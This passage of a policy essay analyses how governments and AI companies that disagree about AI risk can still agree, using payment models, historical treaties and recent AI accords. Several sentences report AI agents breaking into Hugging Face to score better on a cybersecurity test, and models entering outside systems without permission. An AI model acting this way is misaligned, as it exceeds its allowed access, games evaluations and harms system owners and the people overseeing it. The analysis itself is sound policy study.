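Suppose the pessimist can't tell whether the other party is a sincere optimist or a bluffer, and thinks it is sincere with probability *s*. If the pessimist pays 95 units, it gets a treaty either way and gains 305. If it refuses, it gains 400 from a bluffer and nothing from a sincere optimist, or 400 × (1 − *s*) on average. Paying is therefore better when *s* is above 95 / 400, or about 24%. With the two-year review, the payment is only 16.6 units and the threshold falls to about 4.2%, so a design that lowers the payment also makes bluffing matter less.

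The pessimist could also offer terms that only a sincere optimist would accept. For example, it could pay 102 units now if the recipient agrees to return 300 should the capability trigger fire. An optimist who gives this a 2% chance expects to return 6 units, which leaves it with 96, just enough to cover its loss. A bluffer who gives it a 50% chance expects to return 150, so it would do better to stop pretending and sign without payment. The recipient would have to deposit the 300 units in advance, because it might refuse to pay once the trigger had fired. An optimist who trusts AI would also reject these terms, so its repayment would have to depend on an incident instead.

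### Repeated demands

A single payment doesn't guarantee lasting restraint. If the pessimist pays for a ten-year constraint entirely at the start, the optimist could ask for more in the third year. The pessimist values each remaining year of the constraint at 50 units and loses 10 by complying, so it would pay up to 40 a year to keep the constraint, whatever it had already spent.

Annual instalments limit how much the pessimist can lose if the optimist leaves, but they give the optimist a chance to renegotiate every year. The parties can make renegotiation harder by fixing the payments for the whole term, as the seal treaty fixed its shares of the catch. The ozone fund shows that regular renegotiation can also hurt the recipients.

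Payments may also attract new claimants, roughly as Kopp feared. A government with no serious AI programme might announce one in the hope of being paid to stop. The treaty could reserve payments for parties that already had at least a set amount of computing power on a date before the negotiations began. Parties that started later would have to accept the constraint without payment if they joined, so some might stay out.

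### Several payers and a rich optimist

When several pessimists would benefit from the optimist signing, each may wait for another to pay. Suppose five pessimists would each gain 400 units if the optimist signed, and any one of them could pay the required 95 units alone. They decide independently, and each pays with the same probability. Each is indifferent between paying and waiting when the chance that none of the others will pay is 95/400, or about 24%. The chance that nobody pays is then about 17%. It would be about 6% with two pessimists and 22% with twenty.

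With a fixed scale of contributions, nobody has to guess how much each party will pay. Members of the ozone fund use one based on the scale for the UN budget, whereas Ecuador asked governments, companies and individuals to give any amount they chose. Pessimists could also make pledges that bind them only if the total reaches the amount the optimist requires, so that nobody risks paying for a treaty that never happens.

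A harder problem is that the optimist may be the richest and most advanced party. Scher and colleagues regard participation by the United States and China as key to any AI agreement. A leading developer would give up much more under a constraint than a country with a small AI industry would. In the worked example, a single pessimist can pay at most 400 units, so it can't reach an agreement once the optimist's sacrifice exceeds 405.

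Suppose a constraint would be worth 400 units to each of five pessimists, so that together they could pay up to 2,000 for it. If it cost the optimist 1,000, each pessimist could contribute 201 and still be 199 better off. But they would have to be able to raise the money, and a poor country might not be able to, even if it stood to lose everything in a catastrophe. A government that expects AI to bring military supremacy might also refuse any sum its neighbours could offer.

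The ozone fund moves money from rich countries to poorer ones, and the Yasuní scheme was meant to do the same. Neither is good evidence of whether worried countries could pay a superpower to accept constraints. Those countries might have more success with the superpower's companies, which care about access to foreign markets and public contracts.

### Pressure instead of payment

A threat makes it worse to stay outside the agreement, instead of making it better to join as a payment does. In the worked example, the optimist would sign if it stood to lose more than 95 units by refusing. If the threat works, the pessimist never has to carry it out and keeps the whole 400 units.

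In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose this approach for slowing AI. They argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. The threat could cover trade in general, or only China's access to advanced chips and computing power.

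Threats that fail are expensive to carry out. Suppose cutting trade would cost the optimist 100 units and the pessimist 60. The pessimist could instead pay the optimist 95 units for a certain net gain of 305, so the threat is better only if it has at least a 79% chance of working. The optimist may also doubt that the pessimist would carry it out, since cutting trade after a refusal would not protect the pessimist.

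A threat to restrict chips is easier to believe, because the pessimist might carry it out whether or not the optimist gave in. If the restriction lowered the risk by even one percentage point, it would be worth 100 units to the pessimist. Paying the optimist in chips does the opposite, raising the risk that the treaty is meant to lower.

China can also apply pressure. An analyst quoted by Domino Theory says that China's control of rare earths has balanced the American advantage in chips and created "a form of mutual deterrence". ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* adds that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and so has less to fear from tariffs. In Bresnick's account, Washington relaxed its controls after Beijing restricted rare earths. These exchanges make a 79% chance of success look optimistic.

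Salib's proposal also assumes that the United States is the more worried party, although it appeared three weeks after Trump had called the danger a hoax, when China was asking for guardrails. The objection Salib attributes to China is about its rank rather than the size of the risk. A Chinese government that fully accepted the pessimist's 10% might still refuse to be second forever, and heavy pressure could convince it that safety was only a pretext for keeping it there. Letting China catch up to an agreed level before both sides stopped would meet that objection, but the United States would give up some of its lead.

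An offer can also combine pressure with reward. The United States could keep its chip controls in place and promise to relax some of them if China accepted limits on AI development. This offer depends on strict enforcement, because China has no reason to make concessions for the removal of controls it can already evade. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, instead describes an American choice between trading away technology controls and enforcing them strictly.

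## Treaties signed while the threat was disputed

Governments have sometimes signed treaties against a danger that some of them doubted. In 1987 they agreed to cut chemicals that might be destroying the ozone layer, before measurements had shown a clear loss of ozone over most of the world. In 1983 members of a treaty on marine pollution voted to stop dumping radioactive waste at sea while experts studied whether the dumping did any harm. In 2018 nine states and the European Union agreed to keep commercial fishing out of a part of the Arctic Ocean where there had never been any.

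All three agreements contain clauses that made them easier for doubters to accept, but it is less clear whether those clauses persuaded anyone. The doubters might have signed anyway because they had little to lose or were under pressure.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes how courts and legislatures reach decisions when their members disagree about basic principles. The members accept the same rule without settling why it is right, which Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. For example, people may support protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

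Such agreements can leave open either the details or the theory behind them. Legislators may tell an agency to keep its rules "reasonable" and let others argue later about what that means. People may agree on a 60 mph speed limit while holding different theories of punishment. Sunstein is most interested in agreements on specific outcomes, because judges have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together.

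Proposals for AI treaties include terms that postpone the dispute over risk and terms that governments can accept without resolving it. A duty to pause if a model poses an "unacceptable risk" postpones the dispute until the test results arrive. A cap of 10²⁴ operations on training limits what developers may do without requiring governments to agree on the reasons for it.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, hoping to unite people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, with people who worry about much more powerful future systems. Both groups might support limits on military AI, or rules for publishing research that criminals could misuse. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a disagreement looks hard to resolve and action is urgent. They warn that the agreement may be brittle, because nobody has worked out when it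 will stop suiting one side. They also warn that it may shrink to a vague principle such as "responsible AI".

However, both of these groups already want AI policy to change. The optimist in the worked example would sign only for some other benefit worth more than the 95 units it expects to lose. If the constraint also prevented ordinary cyberattacks that would have caused the optimist 120 units of losses, it would gain 25 units by signing, even if it still thought the pessimist's fears were absurd.

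### Ozone: a framework, then cuts

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up to the layer and release chlorine that destroys it. Eleven years later governments met in Vienna to sign a convention on the problem. Tolba (1985), the head of the UN Environment Programme, told them in *Facing a Distant Threat* that nobody had yet recorded a statistically significant loss of total ozone. Experts did not agree on one theory, and their understanding had changed even between working meetings.

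The Vienna Convention dealt with this uncertainty by requiring very little. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties had to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but the convention set no limit on CFCs. A government that thought the theory of ozone depletion was wrong could sign it and expect the research to confirm its view.

Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, but this did not settle the dispute. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly because it did not fit their models. He adds that thirty years of measurements showed no meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, and that the few ground-level readings of ultraviolet radiation had fallen. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so he had some reason to stress how bold the treaty was,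 but Tolba's speech supports his account of the measurements.

The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted deep cuts. Some of this resistance was commercial. Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. President Reagan's cabinet also had doubters, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Many developing countries were indifferent, and an Indian diplomat called ozone a "rich man's problem".

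The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required much more of its parties than the 1985 Vienna Convention had. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below it from mid-1998. The United States had wanted a 95% cut. Several clauses in the treaty, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), made these cuts easier to accept or harder to avoid.

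The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to reassess its cuts with the help of expert panels in 1990 and at least every four years after that. A government that expected research to show CFCs were harmless could make its case well before the 50% cut was due.

A declassified American options paper in the National Security Archive shows that the European Community and Japan wanted the deepest cut, from 20% to 50%, to require an approving vote. Canada, the Nordic countries and others wanted it to be "semi-automatic", and they largely won. The cut would happen unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Worried countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore protect it. Since the European Community and Japan signed despite losing this argument, the voting rule can't have persuaded them.

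The parties to the Montreal Protocol could change the size and timing of the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals could bind everyone, including those who voted against. Doubters could block a change only if they made up more than a third of the votes or more than half of the consumption. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. In November 1992 the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment in Copenhagen. The adjustments bound every party within ten months, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, but UNEP reported more than two years later that only 44 of 148 parties had ratified the amendment.

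The Montreal Protocol made an exception for CFC plants that were already planned. The Soviet Union was building new plants, and the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that the treaty would let it finish them. A country could add a plant's output to its 1986 baseline if it had begun or contracted for the plant before the treaty's adoption, had provided for it in national law before 1987, and completed it by the end of 1990. The country's annual consumption could not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person, which for about 280 million Soviet citizens meant a ceiling of 140,000 tonnes, roughly a fifth of world output at the time. The Soviet delegation still wanted more flexibility, as its declaration in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) records, but it considered the text ready to sign.

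Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay every cut by ten years, and later received help from the Multilateral Fund. The treaty also discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and a ban on products containing them was to follow.

Most of the scientific dispute ended soon after the signing. In March 1988, before the treaty took effect, an international panel reported that ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had fallen by a small but significant amount since 1969, and that CFCs were the cause. Governments therefore signed the treaty while they disagreed about the danger but carried it out after most of them had come to agree, so their compliance is weak evidence of how a party that still doubts a risk behaves when it has to pay for the cuts. In London in June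 1990, the parties used the scheduled assessments to tighten the cuts (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990).

Most countries complied with the Montreal Protocol. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production after the Soviet economy collapsed, and stopped only at the end of 2000, with the help of foreign funding. In the 2010s, some factories in eastern China used a banned CFC to make foam until scientists detected it in the atmosphere and the authorities acted.

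### Radioactive waste: a pause for study

The London Convention of 1972 banned the dumping of highly radioactive waste at sea but let countries dump less radioactive waste under a permit. Ten years later Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland were still dropping drums of it into the north-east Atlantic, and Japan hoped to start in the Pacific. In February 1983 Kiribati and Nauru, two Pacific island states, asked for a complete ban. The dumping countries believed the deep ocean would dilute the waste until it was harmless. Spain proposed that everyone stop while experts reviewed the evidence, and the members adopted this moratorium by 19 votes to 6.

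The moratorium was not legally binding, so governments that doubted the danger risked little if it passed. The promise of a study may have satisfied some of them, but Britain voted against the moratorium and planned to dump more waste that summer. The ship never sailed because British transport unions refused to handle the waste.

In 1985 the experts reported no scientific or technical reason to treat sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the waste, if it met the same radiation standards. This was close to what the dumping countries had argued. A majority of members still extended the moratorium and asked for wider studies covering legal, economic and social aspects. As with whaling, the pause continued after a review that favoured the sceptics, because the members had never agreed on what result would end it.

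The moratorium also had no inspectors. In 1993 a Russian government report revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly dumped radioactive waste for decades, including submarine reactors that still contained fuel. That October Russia poured liquid waste into the Sea of Japan, which outraged the Japanese public. The next month the members voted for a permanent ban on dumping radioactive waste. No country voted against it, but five abstained, including Britain, France and Russia.

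The 1993 ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea made two concessions to doubters. Any country could exempt itself by objecting within 100 days, and the members would review the science every 25 years. Russia used the exemption and did not accept the ban until 2005. The exemption let the majority go ahead without Russia, but it also meant that the ban did not bind the country with the worst dumping record.

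### Arctic fishing: a ban before the industry

The high seas at the centre of the Arctic Ocean cover about 2.8 million square kilometres, slightly more than the Mediterranean. Ice used to cover them all year, but a large part of it has melted in recent summers. In 2018 the five countries with coasts around this area signed an agreement with China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union to keep commercial fishing out until scientists know more about the fish.

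In the 1980s, fleets from several countries fished heavily for pollock in an unregulated part of the Bering Sea. The stock collapsed in the early 1990s, before governments had agreed on limits, and it has not recovered. The parties had this recent example, but it was unclear whether the central Arctic would ever have enough fish to attract a fleet, and some governments saw no urgency. Countries with distant-water fleets also had to consider whether a temporary ban would shut them out permanently.

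The duration clause addresses both concerns. The ban lasts sixteen years from June 2021, then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. One sceptical government can end it in 2037, whereas ending the whaling ban takes three-quarters of the votes. While the fishing ban is in force, the parties run a joint research programme, may allow some exploratory fishing, and meet every two years to consider whether the evidence justifies rules for a commercial fishery.

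The parties gave up the chance to catch fish that might never come. A government that thought fishing there was unlikely to become profitable during the ban expected to lose little by signing. The same would be true of the optimist who doubts that powerful AI is coming and is asked to sign an AI safety agreement. The parties appear to have complied, but surveys have found few fish in the area, so their compliance has not yet been tested.

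| Agreement | Main doubters | What they gave up | Clause that made it easier to accept | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone framework, 1985 | European Community, Japan, Soviet Union | Almost nothing | Research first, no limits | Easy |
| Ozone cuts, 1987 | The same countries, and part of the US cabinet | Half of their CFCs | Assessments, delays, exception for planned plants | Good, with lapses in Russia and China |
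| Dumping moratorium, 1983 | Britain and other nuclear states | A cheap way to dispose of waste | Pause for study, not binding | Secret Soviet dumping |
| Dumping ban, 1993 | Britain, France, Russia | The right to resume | Opt-out, review every 25 years | Good, but Russia stayed out until 2005 |
| Arctic fishing, 2018 | States that saw no urgency or feared exclusion | Fishing that might never pay | Sixteen-year limit, one party can end it | Good, but untested |

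### Other reasons why they signed

Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers was initially sceptical of regulation, but in May 1987 it calculated that a freeze and a 20% cut in ozone-depleting chemicals would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the cost. At that ratio, a government could think the harm from ozone depletion 100 times less likely than the council did and still break even.

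The optimist and the pessimist in the worked example also differ by a factor of 100, but the constraint's benefit to the pessimist is only 5 times its cost. If the constraint cost 5 units instead of 100, the pessimist's ratio of benefit to cost would also be 100 to 1, and the optimist would break even. A ratio that high probably explains more about the ozone treaty than any of its clauses do. The council's ratio applied only to the United States, though, and governments with large chemical industries did not necessarily accept it.

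Cheap substitutes explain the signing less well than they seem to. Benedick says that the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than expected because the treaty guaranteed a market for them. The signatories could not have known that this would happen. But an American coalition of about 500 CFC producers and users had accepted international controls a year before the signing, so it is unlikely to have expected the controls to ruin its members. Countries that stopped dumping nuclear waste could store it on land, and the Arctic signatories had no fishing fleets there to withdraw.

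Domestic pressure mattered a great deal in the United States. Secretary of State George Shultz warned that without a treaty the country might have to impose controls on its own industry, because courts were likely to order them. In June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to call for an automatic cut of at least 50%, according to a declassified memo in the National Security Archive. An American who doubted the threat was therefore choosing between cuts that also bound foreign rivals and cuts that did not. In the worked example, an optimist that had to bear the 100 units either way would gladly sign a treaty that made its rival do the same.

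Hodel and his allies never changed their minds. Some opponents within the administration suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Reagan overruled them, and the White House kept the decision quiet. The American signature therefore shows that a government can join a treaty while some of its officials doubt the threat, but not that the treaty's terms persuaded those officials.

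American power helped bring about the ozone treaty, but it doesn't explain all three cases. In the ozone talks, the United States asked for a 95% cut and settled for 50%. It also voted against the 1983 dumping moratorium, which passed anyway.

If we allow for these explanations, the best evidence that a clause mattered is the exception for planned plants, which answered a specific Soviet objection, and the Soviet Union joined. The time limit on the Arctic ban probably helped too. Both clauses reduced a sacrifice that was already modest, and none of these cases shows that a clause led a determined sceptic to accept a large sacrifice.

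### How much of this applies to AI

To an optimist, the constraints that pessimists want on AI would have much greater downsides relative to their benefits than the limits on CFCs did. Rivals also have more to gain from breaking an AI agreement. A country that kept making CFCs could win some customers, but trade bans limited how many, and the extra sales would not have given it military supremacy. A developer can use a forbidden AI model internally, for research or weapons, without exporting anything, so trade restrictions would have to apply to the chips needed to build the model.

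Finke argues that a research-only first stage like the Vienna Convention was tolerable because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. He is right about the speed, but ozone depletion was less predictable than he suggests. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled without any visible effect, then passed about two parts per billion, and the ozone collapsed each spring. Satellites had measured the collapse, but their software rejected the readings as errors because such low values were impossible according to the models. AI monitors designed around an optimist's expectations could also reject real warning signs as errors.

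Adjusting limits by vote would suit AI, since a cap on computation needs frequent revision, but the ozone treaty's timetable would be too slow. The secretariat had to circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and a decision normally took effect six months after the parties received it. In the earlier example, effective compute grew ninefold in a year, so an AI cap could be nine times too loose by the time a new one took effect. The parties could shorten both periods, but an optimist would then have less time to object.

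An AI treaty could copy the Soviet exception for planned CFC plants by exempting data centres under construction on a certain date, if their owners finished them by a deadline and stayed below a ceiling. This would reduce what a leading developer had to give up. It would be riskier than the Soviet exception, because each extra CFC plant did only a little more damage, while a single exempt data centre could be used to train a model that causes a catastrophe.

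Optimists may also be willing to pay for research. In 1985 the British government, which then opposed strict controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole. The American Chemical Manufacturers Association took over the funding. Its members hoped that controls would prove unnecessary but wanted to know either way. An AI company that is confident its models are safe has the same reason to fund independent tests, as long as it does not choose which results to publish.

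AI agreements could follow the Arctic agreement and ban something before anyone makes money from it. Suppose governments capped training runs at a hundred times the size of the largest one planned. If developers tripled the computation they used each year, the cap would restrict nobody for about four years, so even a party confident that the risk was low might sign. But with efficiency also tripling each year, effective compute would grow a hundredfold in about two years. Developers could then build the models the cap was meant to prevent about two years before it restricted anyone, unless the parties had also agreed to lower it as efficiency improved.

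## What AI companies and governments have signed or proposed despite disagreement

The ozone, dumping and fishing treaties required little of most of their doubters, and the first AI agreements require even less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a safety accord with Amodei, fifteen days after calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. Although neither had changed his mind about the danger, they agreed on a system of audits that doesn't require any company to delay a model.

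### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, China's Zhipu AI and France's Mistral AI. Leading figures at these companies disagreed about the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was already warning of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity.

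Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't stay below the thresholds. This if-then commitment included no payment, penalty or outside judge.

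Optimists could sign because each company set its own thresholds. An optimistic company could choose thresholds it never expected to reach, and its signature would then give a pessimist little protection. Suppose, in the worked example, that each party's compliance removes a quarter of the risk, a reduction the pessimist values at 250 units. If the optimist's threshold has an 80% chance of triggering action in time, the pessimist can expect 200 units of protection from the optimist's promise. If the chance is only 10%, the expected protection falls to 25 units.

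Governments had more trouble agreeing on a common standard. The day after the companies signed, more than two dozen countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit. The Paris declaration set no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

The companies' later record was mixed. By the spring of 2025, about a dozen of the twenty had published a framework. xAI published only a draft by the February deadline and released the final version in August, three months after its own deadline. That month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Some companies applied safeguards when their models approached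 the thresholds the companies had set. But in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, and under the Seoul text, the other signatories had no way to object.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of rapid progress, then said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

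A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They warned that AI automating its own research might advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such research. The letter doesn't call for a slowdown now, but the signatories want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

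The letter had 1,224 signatures soon after publication, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta (Shengjia Zhao). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* collects the signatories' own statements, which differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a deadly race and says people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Another OpenAI employee opposes stopping AI and promises to fight any permanent pause.

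Some ambiguous wording helped the signatories agree. The letter says society may need time to address "emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complains that the public will take this phrase to mean models that break out of tests, while many signatories mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized".

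The signatories were not a representative sample of the industry. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, and xAI's were missing. The letter is therefore better evidence of agreement among people who worry about AI to different degrees than of agreement between them and people who don't worry about it.

It also requires nothing of its signatories. It contains no trigger, date, payment or penalty, and only proposes tools that later agreements could use. In the worked example, suppose the parties can't run an if-then treaty without such tools. The treaty was worth 350 units to the pessimist and 2 units to the optimist who doubts that powerful AI is coming, so this optimist would contribute up to 2 units towards the tools. The optimist who trusts AI would lose 86 units under the same treaty. If this optimist is a state,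 it can let others build the tools and then refuse to sign. A company can't opt out of a law that way, so one that trusts its AI has a reason to oppose even building the tools.

### The US–China incident channel

The American and Chinese governments took a small step towards international coordination two months later, though not necessarily because of the letter. On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, when Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet again in Shenzhen. At the end of November, Amodei welcomed the channel but still wanted the United States to keep its export controls.

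That month the two governments disagreed openly about the danger, but neither has to believe in an AI catastrophe to want a hotline. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without instructions. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack.

Suppose the channel costs each side 1 unit to run, and the optimist expects to lose only 10 units to catastrophe. If the channel could only prevent catastrophes, it would have to remove a tenth of the risk for the optimist to break even. But if it also has a 1% chance of preventing a 200-unit loss from an ordinary crisis, that benefit alone is worth 2 units, whatever either side thinks about catastrophe.

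The channel has a trigger of a sort, since an incident prompts the two sides to talk, but the announcement did not require them to restrict AI afterwards and set no penalty for staying silent. Much will depend on what each side counts as an incident. The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, and China agreed to buy American coal. There is no sign that either side offered these terms in return for talks on AI.

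Countries can set up a hotline before they agree to any limits. The United States and the Soviet Union created theirs in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Three days after the announcement with China, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six American companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

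Their stated views of the danger differed widely. Huang had just put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero, while Musk had said in 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10–20% chance of ending humanity. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in an investor prospectus leaked the same week, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

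The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
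3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which is a weak form of review clause. The accord has no end date, no payment and no legal penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds a problem, the company should fix it, but the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training.

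The duty to prevent hacking addresses a danger that even optimists could see. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The signatories could agree to prevent more such incidents without deciding whether they were warnings of something much worse.

The accord also left open whether laws should follow, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled. The accord could therefore be signed both by pessimists who hoped it would lead to a law and by optimists who hoped it would prevent one.

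### Amodei's outline for a law

Two months later Amodei published an outline for federal legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee. A speed limit would restrict how soon a new model could help to build its successors. The fifth principle is pacing frontier development. Amodei sees promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

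The government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. The outline goes well beyond the accord and includes an if-then obligation that would have legal force, but it is a proposal and binds nobody unless Congress acts.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Companies already use AI to write code and make their chips more efficient, and Amodei doesn't want to ban all such work. But he thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their own successors without human understanding, and the waiting period separates that from the work he would allow.

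### Why a fixed wait needs no agreed probability

Before a government can block a dangerous model, someone has to decide that its risk is unacceptable, and optimists and pessimists will decide differently. Lifland supports giving governments this power, but thinks disputes over its use are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. An inspector can enforce a waiting period without estimating the chance of catastrophe, because the inspector needs to know only when training ended, whether the model is much more capable than earlier ones, and whether the company has used it for research since.

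The parties' beliefs still affect whether they accept the rule. Suppose waiting costs each party 5 units and removes 5% of the risk. The wait is worth 0.10 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 50 units to the pessimist but only 0.5 units to the optimist, who would refuse it without a payment of at least 4.5 units.

How much a wait slows research also depends on how much the new model would speed it up. If the model would make research *s* times as fast, a company that waits *W* days before using it falls behind by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The loss is less than *W* days because the research the company does during the wait would still have taken *W*/*s* days with the model.

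| Effect of the new model on research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 81 days |

An optimist who doubts that AI can do much to improve itself expects to lose about eight days per model, and might accept that. An optimist who expects rapid and safe progress would lose far more. The parties do not have to agree on how much AI will accelerate research, because the wait slows development most when that acceleration is greatest.

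The parties must still agree on what counts as "significantly" more capable, and a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement. The wait also ends whether or not researchers have found a problem, unless the agency extends it. Any extension would probably depend on how dangerous the agency thought the model was, which is what the parties disagree about.

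### Anthropic's shorter wait and training delay

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company describes this as an experiment. Amodei said it might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The newspaper sees the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier.

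This fits the earlier calculation, in which a company that acts alone gets much less protection for the same sacrifice.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

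Neither measure depends on an agreement, and no outsider can punish Anthropic for abandoning them. They suggest that a pessimist will sometimes accept a real delay even if others don't, but a shorter one than it wants everyone to accept.

### The objection that the proposals are too weak

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the delay would total only 6 × 14 = 84 days. If research continued with the older models, and each new model would have doubled the speed of research, the formula above gives a total delay of 42 days.

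Lifland, who is slightly less critical, estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait while AI took over its research, this would delay full automation by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. He thinks the experiment is worthwhile, partly as practice, but he would make the wait longer and prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

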